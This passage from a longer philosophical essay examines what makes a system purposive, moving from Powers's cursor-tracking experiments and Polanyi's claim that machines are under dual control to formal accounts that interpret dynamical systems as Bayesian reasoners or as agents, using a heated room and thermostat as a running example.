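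He also asked them to move the cursor in a slow rhythm. Without a disturbance, the handle and the cursor moved in the same pattern. Once the disturbance began, the cursor kept roughly to its rhythm while the handle's movements became irregular. Powers judged this by eye, which he admitted was not good enough for serious work. An observer who had recorded only the subject's arm might have concluded that the behaviour had become erratic.

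In the simpler tasks, the correlation between handle and disturbance was normally above 0.99 in magnitude, where 1 is perfect. The correlation between handle and controlled cursor was normally below 0.1. An experimenter looking for the cause of the arm movements would therefore rule out the cursor, even though the disturbance could affect the subject only through the cursor. Powers thought this undermined the basis of experimental psychology.

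His data suggested that the handle's position depended on accumulated error, as the power does in the heater that removes its last degree of shortfall. If so, the cursor's error determines how fast the handle moves. A handle that wanders up and down is rising about as often as it is falling at any given position, so its position has almost no correlation with its speed, and therefore almost none with the cursor's error.

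A low correlation is therefore not a general sign of control. An article in The Psychologist says the theory predicts no reliable statistical relationship between input and output, and Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, claims that no function can relate a thermostat's input to its output. But the proportional heater has such a function, P = 1.9(20 − T), and without noise its power has a perfect negative correlation with the room's temperature. Someone with a crude thermometer might miss the relationship because the temperature changes so little.

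To demonstrate the behavioural illusion, Powers changed the effect of the handle to

g(x) = Ax + Bx³

where x is the handle's position. He chose A and B so that the effect per unit of movement, A + Bx², was three times as great at the edge of the screen as at the centre. If moving the handle to the end of its range just cancels the largest disturbance, cancelling half of that disturbance requires moving it about 73% of the way. The subjects' movements followed this curve, their errors stayed at about 2%, and most of them noticed nothing different. The curve was a property of the computer program, yet it appeared in the record as a law of human behaviour.

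In a harder version, the handle worked backwards near the centre, which turned negative feedback into positive feedback there. A few subjects complained that the handle was broken, but they learned to skip quickly across that region to where the feedback was negative again. A simulation did the same whether Powers gave it a linear or a non-linear response. Another simulation, with three levels of control and 2% random noise, matched a real subject's results in everything except the first move.

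### Picking out the controlled variable

In the fifth experiment, four cursors moved up and down side by side, each with its own disturbance. The handle moved the first and third cursors one way and the second and fourth the other way, always by equal amounts. Powers asked the subject to choose one cursor and hold it steady. The handle affected all four cursors and the subject could see them all, but only the chosen one stayed still.

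To find it from the records, Powers used a stability factor, which *Living Control Systems* gives as

S = 1 − √(V_exp / V_obs)

V_obs is the observed variance of the cursor's position. V_exp is the variance expected if the handle and the disturbance had moved independently, which is the sum of the variances that each would produce alone. S is zero if the behaviour does nothing to steady the cursor, negative if it stabilises the cursor, and positive if it makes the cursor less stable. For controlled cursors, S was typically between −4 and −9, so their positions varied between a fifth and a tenth as widely as expected. For the other cursors, S was between −1 and +1 in short runs and close to zero over ten minutes.

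The same calculation works for the heated room. Suppose it is 0 °C outside on half of the evenings and −10 °C on the rest, and the room's temperature settles each time. If the weather and the heater varied independently, the room's temperature would have a standard deviation of about 6.9 degrees. The actual standard deviation is 0.25 degrees, so S is about −27. If the heater is stuck at 1.9 kW, S is zero.

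Nothing in this calculation refers to a purpose. But the tank of water at 20 °C would also score about −27 on these evenings if it were large enough not to cool noticeably. If the variance test were the only test, any passive system that opposes disturbances well would pass.

Powers also required checking that the system senses the variable. When he covered the chosen cursor with cardboard, the subject lost control of that cursor, while covering the others had no effect. He did not offer this check as a way to exclude passive systems, although he elsewhere criticised Wiener for failing to distinguish a homing missile from a compass, which he considered passive and without purpose. The check does exclude the tank, which has no sensor to cover, but it is harder to apply to the ceramic heater, which is its own sensor.

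The test also helps with two older difficulties. Scheffler had objected that keeping the butter soft would count as a goal of the heater. An experimenter can cool the butter with a little ice and see that the heater doesn't respond. The reading lamp can show that the heater controls the temperature of its sensor, not of the room. A cold spell cannot show which of the two it controls, but when the lamp is on, the heater cancels nearly all of the lamp's effect on the sensor while the room goes cold.

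The test can reject a wrong guess about the controlled variable, but someone still has to think of the right one. Powers found at least 16 aspects of the four-cursor display that a subject could hold constant, such as the gap between two neighbouring cursors or the alignment of three. When he asked subjects to control something other than the position of a single cursor, most were baffled at first, and some needed broad hints. Observers have the same trouble. *Control blindness* (Willett, Marken and colleagues, 2017) reports three studies in which participants had to say what a person in a tracking task was trying to do. Most failed to work out that the person was controlling the position of a knot between two rubber bands.

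### Whether the reference value is the purpose

Powers thought that psychologists had missed this partly because of a diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948). An arrow labelled "input" enters the diagram from the left and meets the feedback at a subtractor, and the difference between them drives the output. The arrow is the reference signal, but many life scientists took it for a sensory input. Engineers draw it coming from outside because the user of a machine sets it. Powers argued that in an organism the reference signal comes from inside, and that the senses belong where the diagram shows the feedback branching off from the output. Anyone who confuses the reference signal with sensory input will treat a stimulus as a command. The diagram also leaves out disturbances, so readers cannot see what the changes in output are for.

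He found a similar mistake in engineers' tracking experiments, which treat any distance between the cursor and a mark as the subject's error. A pilot who wants to lose height may keep the artificial horizon above its mark, and that distance is then not an error for him. Experimenters avoid the problem by telling subjects to aim at the mark, but this hides the subjects' ability to choose a reference value.

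Powers took "purpose" to be another name for this kind of internal reference signal. This avoids the 1943 definition's trouble with final states. An experimenter can also measure a reference value without asking the subject, as Powers did when people chose their own position for the cursor.

However, the experimenter measures q_i*, which is not quite the reference value. With the heater's dial at 20 °C, q_i* is 19 °C if an outside temperature of 0 °C counts as no disturbance, and 19.5 °C if 10 °C does. The gap between q_i* and the reference value shrinks as the loop gain grows. If the heater responded ten times as strongly, the room would settle at 19.9 °C when it was 0 °C outside. The difference hardly matters in a good control system, but in a weak one the experimenter needs to know the loop gain, or what counts as zero error, before inferring the reference value.

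A reference value also seems too small to be a whole purpose. A subject who holds the cursor at the centre may be doing it to help the experimenter or to earn a fee. Powers answered that control systems form a hierarchy, in which higher systems act by changing the reference values of lower ones. A driver adjusting his mirror wants to centre the image of the rear window. He must first bring his hand to the mirror, which he does by continually changing the position at which he holds his hand. The next level up explains why he holds it at each position. This is an attractive account of means-end control, since a fixed reference value at one level can require constantly changing ones below it. But the tracking experiments mainly test the bottom of the hierarchy, and Powers admitted that his account of the higher levels relied more on reason and supposition than on hard data.

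Yin adopts Powers's theory and is willing to call a thermostat a teleological machine. Like von Glasersfeld, however, he stresses that its user sets the goal.

### Replications and objections

Richard Marken's online demonstration, *Nature of Control* (2014), lets anyone repeat the basic experiment. He reports that mouse movements typically have a correlation stronger than −0.99 with the disturbance and between −0.2 and 0.2 with the cursor, and that a simple model's movements correlate at about 0.99 with the person's own. In *Motor Control as the Control of Perception* (2013), Marken, Mansell and Khatib extended the method beyond cursor position by asking sixteen undergraduates to control a shape, a motion or a sequence in an animated display.

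*On the Accuracy and Reliability of Predictions by Perceptual Control Theory* reports a stricter trial whose only subject was the paper's author. In 1988 the author tracked a target in eight runs with no disturbance to the cursor, fitted the model's constants to the results, and used the model to predict what would happen when a random disturbance also acted on the cursor. The paper revisits these predictions five years later and describes them as very accurate. Predicting new behaviour is better evidence than fitting old behaviour, though one person who knew the theory is a narrow sample.

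Parker, Willett and colleagues (2020) reviewed the tracking experiments in *A systematic evaluation of the evidence for perceptual control theory*. They concluded that tracking involves controlling perceptions and that the models capture differences between individuals, but they called for more comparisons between models. Such comparisons are important because Powers had claimed that no other approach could explain his results, and a good fit cannot establish this unless somebody has tested the alternatives. Warren Mansell was an author of the review as well as of the studies with the rubber bands and the undergraduates, so independent replications would be stronger evidence.

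An early objection was that control models are only analogies between people and machines. In 1960 the president of the Society of Engineering Psychologists said that whenever anyone used the word "model", he replaced it with "analogy". Powers replied that the analogy ran the other way, since engineers had designed servomechanisms to take over tasks that people already performed, and had to study people to do it. This is a good answer to the charge that control is foreign to psychology, but it doesn't show that nerves and muscles work the way the engineers' circuits do.

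A more serious rival hypothesis is that the brain predicts disturbances and calculates the output needed to cancel them. Yin objects that for a moving arm this would require knowing the masses of its segments, the properties of its muscles and much else, all in real time. He also says that a thermostat built this way could not control a room's temperature. A simple calculation suggests that it could, but only while the room's leak stayed the same. A heater with a thermometer outdoors and none indoors could supply exactly 0.1 kW for each degree by which the air outside is below 20 °C. In this room it would do better than the feedback heater, holding 20 °C in both kinds of weather. But if an open window doubled the leak when it was 0 °C outside, the room would fall to 10 °C, against 18.1 °C with feedback. Powers considered this method, which engineers call feed-forward, sometimes useful but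 never essential.

Human tracking offers some evidence for prediction. People lag behind a target that moves unpredictably, because their senses and muscles take time to work, but they don't lag when the target repeats a regular path. This has led researchers to propose that the nervous system builds predictive models of the world. Parker, Weightman and colleagues (2020) suggest more simply that people see a moving target slightly ahead of its true position, by an amount that depends on its velocity. Negative feedback could then bring the cursor to the perceived position. If the delay is a tenth of a second and the target is moving at 10 centimetres a second, seeing it one centimetre ahead would remove the lag. But the same shift should also help with unpredictable targets, so the explanation has to account for the lag that remains there.

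The answer affects how an experimenter should use Powers's cardboard strip. Someone who has learned a target's regular path might keep the cursor close to it for a while after the strip hides the cursor. Unless the test also included an unpredictable disturbance, the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the person had not been controlling the cursor.

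## What physical laws leave undetermined in a machine: design and breakdown

Powers's test can identify the variable a heater controls only while the heater is controlling it. If the sensor is connected backwards, an experimenter will find positive feedback and no controlled variable. The occupants will still say that the heater ought to keep the room warm and that it isn't working. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, argued that nobody could reach this verdict from physics and chemistry alone.

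### Polanyi's argument

Polanyi (1968), in *Life's Irreducible Structure*, held that a machine is under dual control by two principles. The laws of nature govern its materials and the forces in them, while its design "harnesses" those laws for a purpose. When a machine breaks down, the laws still apply, but the design no longer restricts them. Colin Duriez, in a commentary on Polanyi, gives the example of a car crushed into a cube in a junkyard, which still obeys the laws it obeyed on the road.

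Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, had already set out most of the steps. Together, the two papers argue as follows:

1. Operational principles define each kind of machine. They state how its parts work together to serve a purpose.
2. These principles take effect through boundary conditions, which include the materials and shapes of the parts and the way they fit together.
3. The laws of physics and chemistry hold for every arrangement of parts, so they don't determine which arrangement a machine has.
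4. The laws alone therefore cannot define a kind of machine, or identify an object as one.
5. Success and failure also depend on the operational principles. A physicist can explain why a machine broke down, but cannot define its working order in purely physical terms.

### What defines a kind of machine

Polanyi's evidence for the first premise came partly from law. A patent on a steam engine covers engines of many sizes and materials, and a court could apply the description even to an engine that no longer runs. He also recalled a dispute between the manufacturers Philips and United Incandescent Lamps over whether the newly invented sodium lamp was a "neon light" under their agreement. One important argument against classifying it as one was that people use sodium lamps to light their surroundings, whereas neon lights are meant to be looked at.

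The philosopher Tihamér Margitay objected that industrial standards specify the dimensions and chemical composition of nuts and bolts, so a single physical description can fit a whole functional kind. Agler, in *What Engineers Can Do but Physicists Can't*, accepts that this objection works against an argument from the variety of materials. He suggests that Polanyi could limit his claim to machines whose parts do vary, or rely on a different argument.

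Great variety within a kind of machine would not prevent physics from describing that kind. Pendulums come in many sizes and materials, but one equation covers them all. Similarly, an electric heater and a gas boiler obey the same equation, with different constants, if the heat each supplies is proportional to how far the room is below its target temperature.

The broken steam engine is a better example for Polanyi. The equations of a working engine no longer describe it, yet it is still a steam engine. An account based only on present behaviour would have to class it with other heavy objects that don't move.

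### Boundary conditions in the equations

Polanyi illustrated the third premise with Galileo's experiments on balls rolling down a slope. Galileo chose the angle of the slope, and the laws of mechanics did not choose it for him. A solid ball that rolls without slipping accelerates at

a = (5/7) g sin θ

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and θ is the angle of the slope. At 10 degrees this is about 1.2 metres per second per second, and at 20 degrees about 2.4. Nobody can derive θ from mechanics, but θ is in the equation, and Galileo could measure it.

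The heated room's parameters C, k and G are also boundary conditions in Polanyi's sense, so anyone who writes down the equation of operation has already included them. Polanyi is right that the laws of nature don't imply the existence of this heater. That doesn't show that the heater is more than physical, because the laws don't imply the existence of any particular hillside either, and geologists treat hillsides as purely physical.

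Polanyi anticipated the comparison. He said that boundary conditions in geology and astronomy are like a test tube, whose shape matters to a chemist only because it contains a reaction, whereas in a machine we are interested in the boundaries themselves. But he added that "by shifting our attention" we can sometimes change a boundary from one type to the other. If so, a hillside and a gutter with the same slope differ at least partly in what people want from them.

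Polanyi's comparison with printing adds to the third premise. The chemistry of ink and paper doesn't determine which words are on a page. If it allowed only one sequence of letters, the page could carry no message. Polanyi made the same point about DNA, whose bases can carry information because chemical forces don't fix their order, as they do for the atoms in a crystal. The heater's sensor has a very small version of this freedom. If the laws of physics allow an electrician to connect it in either of two ways, the choice amounts to one bit of information.

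But physical laws leave the order of letters just as open on a page of random letters, which has no meaning. Polanyi acknowledged that counting the possible arrangements measures only how much information a page could carry. A designer can choose an arrangement because physical laws leave it open, but that openness doesn't make any arrangement the right one.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had imagined a mind that knows the position and velocity of every atom, and such a mind would also know every boundary condition. In 1962 Polanyi made the stronger claim that even its data wouldn't be enough to identify a steam engine. He also argued that no human who looked at the atoms of a frog could tell that they formed a frog. This second point is mainly about the limits of human understanding, since a sufficiently good computer program might find all the frog-shaped objects in the data.

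Ernest Nagel replied to Polanyi at a symposium in New York in December 1967. According to Richard Bube's summary of the discussion, Nagel said that higher-level laws may contain terms that lower-level laws lack, but this does not prove that the lower-level laws cannot explain the higher-level ones. For example, Newton's laws of motion have no term for temperature, but physicists explain the temperature of a room by the motion of its molecules. Polanyi objected that this explanation requires estimates of probability, which a complete list of atoms would not include. The term "in working order" is harder to explain this way because it evaluates the machine as well as describing it.

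### A heater wired backwards

When the electrician swaps the sensor's two wires, G changes from 1.9 to −1.9 in the room's equation and nothing else changes. With the dial at 20 °C and 0 °C outside, the usual formula for the steady state gives

T = (0 − 1.9 × 20) / (0.1 − 1.9) = 21.1 °C

At this temperature the heater supplies 2.1 kW and the walls lose the same amount, but the balance is unstable, so the slightest draught upsets it. With the dial at 18 °C, the balance would be at 19 °C.

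| | Wired correctly | Wired backwards |
|---|---|---|
| G | 1.9 | −1.9 |
| Balance temperature | 19 °C | 21.1 °C |
| What happens to a deviation | Shrinks at 2 per hour | Grows at 1.8 per hour |
| A deviation of 0.1 °C after one hour | 0.014 °C | 0.6 °C |

If the heater can supply at most 3.8 kW, a room that starts slightly above 21.1 °C ends up at 38 °C. A room that starts slightly below 21.1 °C cools until the heater shuts off at 20 °C and then drifts towards the outside temperature.

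The equation predicts this as accurately as it predicts normal running. A physicist could also trace the trouble to the swapped wires, so Polanyi is right that physics can explain the breakdown. But the calculation doesn't show that 1.9 is the correct value of G and −1.9 is a mistake.

Every part of this heater is sound, so looking for damage wouldn't help. Damage also isn't always a failure, since melting is a failure in a heating element but is how a fuse does its job.

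With the heater's wires swapped, the room ends up hot or cold depending on which side of 21.1 °C it started. An engineer might even want this heater as a crude memory, and for that use the correctly wired heater would be faulty.

A standard of success is easy to express mathematically, for example that the room should settle between 18 and 20 °C. The correctly wired heater meets this standard in ordinary winter weather. A standard requiring the room to end up above 30 °C or below 10 °C is just as easy to express. The room's equation is compatible with both standards and gives no reason to prefer either.

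### Where a standard of success could come from

Polanyi answered that people supply the standard, since a machine serves a possible human purpose. The heater with the swapped wires is faulty because its designer and its owner want a warm room. Jonas attributed the same kind of borrowed purpose to torpedoes. Such a purpose can leave it unclear whether a machine is faulty when its designer and user disagree, as they would if someone bought the heater to use as a memory device.

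Agler imagines two physically and chemically identical objects. People invented and use the first, while the second formed by chance in a world without intelligent life. A physicist who examined only the objects could not tell them apart, but on Polanyi's view only the first is a machine. If people later found the second and used it to heat a room, it would presumably acquire a purpose then.

Another possible source is history. In his 1973 paper "Functions", Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. The account also applies to machines. The heater's sensor is there because it lets the heater respond to the room.

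Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, describe how later philosophers, including Ruth Millikan, restated Wright's account in terms of evolution. In this version, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured earlier instances of it. If the factory that wired its heaters at random copied the ones that survived the hard winters, the copies would have the function of warming rooms, even if nobody understood the circuit. A copy with two wires swapped would be faulty because it failed to do what had kept the originals in service.

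On this account a chance duplicate has no function, because it has no history. Mossio and Bich think this dependence on the past is a serious weakness, because an organism's function would then tell us about its ancestors but not about what it does now to stay alive. They add that natural selection requires organisms that can already survive and reproduce, so it cannot be the most basic source of their goals.

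Mossio and Bich's alternative is self-maintenance. Matter and energy constantly flow through a living thing, and structures such as enzymes and blood vessels direct the flow without being used up in it. They call these structures constraints, a term that also covers boundary conditions and parameters. In an organism, the processes that the constraints direct also rebuild the constraints, so that each depends on others. For example, the heart drives the circulation, and the circulation keeps the heart alive. They call this mutual dependence closure. An inclined plane and a ball lack it, because the plane constrains the ball's motion but the motion doesn't produce the plane.

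Closure provides a standard because the organism must work in certain ways or cease to exist. The standard can also vary with circumstances. Barandiaran and Rama point out in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that someone who has not breathed enough for the last two minutes needs to breathe faster.

A system's goal cannot simply be the stable state it settles into. If it were, the system could never fail, because any state it ended up in would be its goal. A heater with swapped wires that warmed the room to 38 °C would have succeeded, and death would count as every animal's main goal.

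An ordinary heater has no closure, because warming the room doesn't rebuild its wires. The warmth may protect the heater by stopping the pipes from bursting, but Mossio and Bich's discussion of rivers suggests that this isn't enough for closure. A river deepens its own bed, yet the cycle of rain and evaporation that feeds it would exist without the river. Similarly, the heater would survive a mild winter switched off, whereas a mouse would die if its heart stopped. Mossio and Bich therefore call the goals of artefacts extrinsic and, like Jonas, criticise feedback definitions of purpose for treating those goals like an organism's own.

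The accounts differ most clearly on duplicates. The last column of the table below gives the hypothetical case of a whole living mouse that has come together by chance.

| Source of the standard | Factory heater with swapped wires | Chance duplicate of that heater | Heart of a chance duplicate of a mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer or user | Faulty | Not faulty, unless someone tries to heat a room with it | No function |
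| History of selection | Faulty, if it is a bad copy of heaters that lasted because they warmed rooms | Not faulty | No function |
| Self-maintenance | No standard of its own | No standard of its own | Has the function of pumping blood |

The bottom row fits the common view that a doctor could treat the new mouse for heart failure without asking about its ancestors. But the self-maintenance account has its own difficulties. Mossio and Bich report disagreement about whether simpler systems that depend on a flow of energy constrain themselves. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it, and if that counts as constraining itself, the account implies that flames have goals. A critic can also ask why ceasing to exist should count as failing rather than just stopping. One answer is that the system's own activity depends on its continued existence. This is true, but it may not satisfy someone who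 thinks that failure requires a point of view.

A history of selection and a closed network of constraints are both physical facts. The equation for the heated room leaves them out, but a larger set of equations could include the factory and its winters, or the chemistry of a mouse. If the standard comes from a designer's intention, the larger description must include the designer, and Malcolm and Goldman disagreed about whether such a description could be wholly physical.

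### A gap in the machine or in its description

Polanyi claimed that dual control creates a real discontinuity between machines and living things on one side and the rest of inanimate nature on the other. His readers have argued about this claim for more than a decade, mostly in the journal *Tradition & Discovery*.

Part of Polanyi's argument concerns his theory of knowledge. A reader is aware of the letters on a page but attends to their meaning, and loses that meaning by staring at the letters. Similarly, someone who understands a heater attends to what its wires do rather than to the wires themselves. Polanyi held that these levels of knowledge correspond to levels in the things known. Margitay denied that one can infer a thing's structure from how people know it, and Agler agrees that Polanyi overstated the connection. Lowney, in *From Epistemology to Ontology to Epistemontology*, also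 finds a one-to-one match implausible, because people can recognise the same object from different clues.

Others are less convinced by Margitay's criticism. In *Emergent Knowledge and Its Challenge to Reductionist Thought*, Héder (2012) rejects the strong correspondence on different grounds, but says Margitay's treatment of machines rests on unfounded assumptions about physics and technical design. In *Margitay on Emergence and Ontological Hierarchy*, Takaki (2012) defends Polanyi's levels of reality using ideas from complex systems research.

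Margitay (2013), in *Without Reductionism*, objects more directly that dual control is inconsistent with standard physics. The heated room supports him, because its equation already determines how the temperature changes and leaves nothing for a second principle to determine. Polanyi accepted that higher principles don't interfere with physical laws. But then the design "controls" the heater only in the sense that the electrician chose its boundary conditions and set them by physical means.

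Agler defends Polanyi by appealing to an object that duplicates a machine by chance. If the made object is a machine and its duplicate is not, a purely physical account of the two misses a real difference. But they differ in their relations to other things, as a genuine banknote differs from a perfect forgery, and nobody concludes that genuine banknotes are subject to an extra kind of control.

Turkis offers the most ambitious reading in *The Metaphysics of Michael Polanyi* (2024). He treats the organising structure of a thing as a formal cause, Aristotle's term for the form that makes something what it is. On his Platonist view, a machine exists as a set of possible relations before anybody invents it. He contrasts this with a 2022 essay by Walter Gulick, who held that uninterpreted things have at best potential meaning. On Gulick's view, the heater's wires form a physical pattern, and people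 give the pattern its meaning.

Polanyi's texts offer some support to both. Gulick (2026), in *Emergence and Steps Toward Neo Polanyianism*, notes that Polanyi tied knowing and being so closely that he identified the emergence of new levels with tacit knowing, the understanding people cannot fully put into words.

In *Downward Causation* (2013), Alicia Juarrero looks for the higher level in chemistry instead. She argues that Polanyi, given the science of his day, attributed the shaping of boundary conditions to an outside agency. Some chemical reactions, however, make products that speed up the same reactions, and she thinks that networks of these reactions can shape their own boundary conditions. If she is right, organisms can have a real higher level of organisation without a designer, although the heater still needs one because it can't rearrange its own wiring.

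## Whether a system's dynamics fix its goals

Gulick held that people give the pattern of a heater's wires its meaning. The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a related view of goals but tied it to prediction. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts a system from the laws that govern its parts, and someone who takes the design stance predicts it from how it is meant to work. Someone who takes the intentional stance ignores the parts, ascribes beliefs and desires to the system, and expects it to act rationally given them. Dennett held that the intentional stance is justified when it helps predict what the system does.

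Both stances predict that the heater is off in the heated room with the reading lamp beside the sensor. From the physical stance, this is because the sensor is at 24 °C and the law 1.9(20 − 24) gives a negative power. From the intentional stance, it is because the heater wants 20 °C and wrongly believes that the room is at 24 °C. The intentional prediction doesn't need the coefficient 1.9.

Whether the intentional stance is useful depends partly on what the predictor already knows. Several researchers have therefore asked the more definite question of which beliefs and goals someone who completely knows a system's dynamics can ascribe to it without contradiction.

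### Reading states as beliefs

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, began with beliefs alone. Their machine has internal states, receives inputs, and follows a rule that gives the probability of each next state. An interpretation adds a model and a map, neither of which need exist physically. The model, φ(s | h), gives the probability of each input s if some hidden fact about the world is h. The map, ψ(h | y), assigns to each internal state y a degree of belief in each h.

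The map can't be just anything, because beliefs have to change sensibly. If input s takes the machine from state y to state y′, the belief at y′ must be what Bayes' theorem gives:

ψ(h | y′) = ψ(h | y) φ(s | h) / Σ ψ(h* | y) φ(s | h*)

where the sum runs over every possible hidden fact h*. (This is the version for a hidden fact that stays the same. They also give one for a fact that changes.)

One of their examples is a counter that goes up by one for each input of +1 and down by one for each input of −1. One can read it as trying to work out which of two biased coins is producing its inputs. The first coin gives +1 three-quarters of the time and the second gives −1 three-quarters of the time. If a count of k represents a belief of 3^k / (1 + 3^k) that the inputs come from the first coin, every step agrees with Bayes' theorem. But the same is true if the coins are biased nine to one and the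 belief is 9^k / (1 + 9^k).

| Count | Belief in the first coin, if the bias is 75% | Belief in the first coin, if the bias is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25% | 10% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 99% |

Nothing in the counter favours either column. A machine with more memory can be interpreted in more ways. Virgo and colleagues describe a machine that counts the two inputs separately, which can be interpreted as estimating the bias of a single coin. Its two counts also determine the difference between them, so the interpretations of the simpler counter apply to it too.

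The beliefs also need not be true. The counter's inputs could come from a thermometer or a faulty telephone line, and the reading with two coins would still be consistent, because consistency concerns only how the machine's states follow one another. Virgo and colleagues conclude that nobody can pick out the correct reading from the dynamics alone. They leave open the possibility that facts outside the machine could settle it, such as what its designer intended or what evolution selected it for.

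In another way, the requirement is very strict. Suppose the counter has a one-in-a-billion chance, at every input, of jumping to any value at all. Virgo and colleagues prove that if every state can follow every other whatever the input, the only consistent readings are trivial ones, in which the machine has the same beliefs in every state. This result depends only on which changes are possible, however improbable they are. The faulty counter would work perfectly for years, yet strictly it would have only trivial beliefs. Real devices are always slightly noisy, so an account of this kind presumably has to allow for approximate reasoning, as Virgo and colleagues recognise.

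### Adding actions and a goal

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) extended the method to goals. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard way to state a decision problem under uncertainty. It specifies the hidden states of the world, the available actions, how each action changes the hidden state, what the sensor then reads, and the reward for each action in each hidden state. Solving it means finding the policy that earns the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

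Their machine has an output that depends on its internal state m. One can interpret it as solving a given POMDP under two conditions:

- Its states represent beliefs about the hidden state that change as Bayes' theorem requires, given its inputs and its own actions.
- In every state its output is the best action for the belief that the state represents.

In symbols, the second condition is ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)), where ω(m) is the machine's output in state m, ψ(m) is the belief assigned to that state, and π* gives the best action for that belief. Biehl and Virgo call the machine together with such a POMDP an agent. The machine never receives the rewards, which belong only to the interpretation.

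To show that such machines exist, they built one from a problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number from 0 to 1, which represents the probability that a hidden variable has the first of its two values. The machine gives one output when this number is below 0.1188 and a second output otherwise. From state 0, one input moves it to 0.25 and the other to about 0.67, as Bayes' theorem requires for Sondik's problem.

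A cruder machine shows that the definition allows several interpretations of the same system. Take an ordinary switching thermostat that checks the room once an hour. When it reads "cold" it enters state A, with the heater on, and when it reads "warm" it enters state B, with the heater off. Suppose that, in the interpretation's model, the room is equally likely to be cold or warm at the next check, whatever the heater does. This model is wrong about heaters, but the definition doesn't require it to be accurate. At least three interpretations with this model then meet both conditions.

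1. State A is certainty that the room is cold, and the reward is for heating cold rooms and leaving warm ones alone.
2. State A is certainty that the room is warm, because the thermostat takes its sensor to be connected backwards, and the reward is for heating warm rooms and leaving cold ones alone.
3. The beliefs are those of the first reading, but every action always earns a reward of zero, so whatever the thermostat does is optimal.

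The dynamics do rule out some combinations of beliefs and goals. The first reading's beliefs can't go with the second reading's goal, since the heater would then be off in cold rooms. But a different goal can fit the same dynamics if the beliefs change to compensate.

### How many readings remain

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) work out how much freedom there is in general. They consider only a system's behaviour, meaning the probabilities of its outputs after any history of inputs and outputs. An interpretation of this behaviour is a teleo-environment, an imagined world that responds to the system's actions with sensor readings and sometimes with a success, which the system may be unable to detect. The system's goal in that world is to make at least one success as likely as possible. If its behaviour is optimal there, one may ascribe this goal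 and the corresponding beliefs to it.

McGregor and colleagues prove that every system fits at least one such description, so fitting one does not distinguish agents from other systems. They also show that a teleo-environment can specify a system's behaviour, meaning that no other behaviour would do as well in it, if and only if the system is deterministic. A heater whose power was set by coin tosses could never be uniquely optimal, because any fixed sequence of powers that the tosses might produce would be just as good.

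The proof for deterministic systems is simple. We can define a world in which success stays possible only while the heater supplies exactly 1.9 kW for each degree its sensor reads below the target. Any deviation makes success permanently impossible, so the working heater is the only optimal system in that world. The same construction works for a heater stuck at 1.9 kW, in a world where any other power rules out success, and for a rock.

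McGregor and colleagues compare this with classical decision theory, where a person's preferences among gambles fix a utility scale except for its zero point and unit, which are also what distinguish Celsius from Fahrenheit. By contrast, the teleo-environments that specify one system can be entirely different in character. McGregor and colleagues accept that it would rarely if ever be fruitful to explain a real agent's behaviour by attributing to it a belief that it must act exactly as it does, and that their framework cannot rank one interpretation above another.

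Beliefs and goals are also hard to separate within a single reading. Suppose that a system's first step has a 90% chance of success. Success leads to world X and failure leads to world Y, but the system can't tell which world it is in. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. The system needs only one success, so it should choose B, which makes success certain, whereas A leaves the chance at 90%. An observer who arrives after the first step could explain the same choice by saying either that the system is sure it is in Y, or that it thinks X much more likely but has nothing left to achieve there.

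The authors suspect that a better ranking of readings may come from limits on what a system can do. Memory is one such limit. In a version of a well-known puzzle, a driver must take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, or never does, he will fail. If he turns off with a probability of one half at each exit, he succeeds a quarter of the time. An observer who didn't know about his memory would find this random driving pointless. A machine's limits are physical facts, so including them would add to the dynamics without adding a purpose.

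### Whether a system would adapt

It is easy to imagine a world that punishes any departure from a system's behaviour, because the behaviour stays the same while the observer looks for a goal to fit it. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) instead consider changes to the real world, and define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water completely, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

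The main example is a mouse on ice, with a square on either side of it. The mouse chooses a direction, but a quarter of the time it slips and goes the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, and going left gets it 30% of the time. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, a mouse that wants cheese will switch to going left. It will also switch if the ice instead becomes so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way.

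These interventions change the rules that connect actions with results, rather than a single result. Kenton and colleagues represent each variable's rule with a second variable, and test which rules respond to changes in which others. With enough of these experiments, and under certain assumptions, their procedure identifies which variables are decisions and which are the outcomes that the decisions serve, without the experimenter needing to know either in advance. Holt tested the theatregoer in a similar way, but moved only the theatre.

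Kenton and colleagues imagine changing the thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. In the heated room, this has the same effect on the equation as swapping the sensor's wires. The thermostat keeps raising the power as the room gets colder, so it is not an agent by their definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most programs trained by reward and then frozen, and they think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

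This definition excludes the tank of water, the compass needle and the ball in the bowl, which were counterexamples to many earlier definitions, but it also excludes the ordinary heater. A heater of Ashby's kind, which reconnects its sensor at random when the room gets too hot or too cold, seems to meet the definition without any help from its designer, since it would eventually find the connection that suits a cooling unit. The definition therefore draws a real distinction between machines, roughly between those that carry out a fixed rule and those that can detect whether their rule works. Most people have a different distinction in mind when they say that a thermostat is trying to keep a room warm.

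### Measuring goal-directedness

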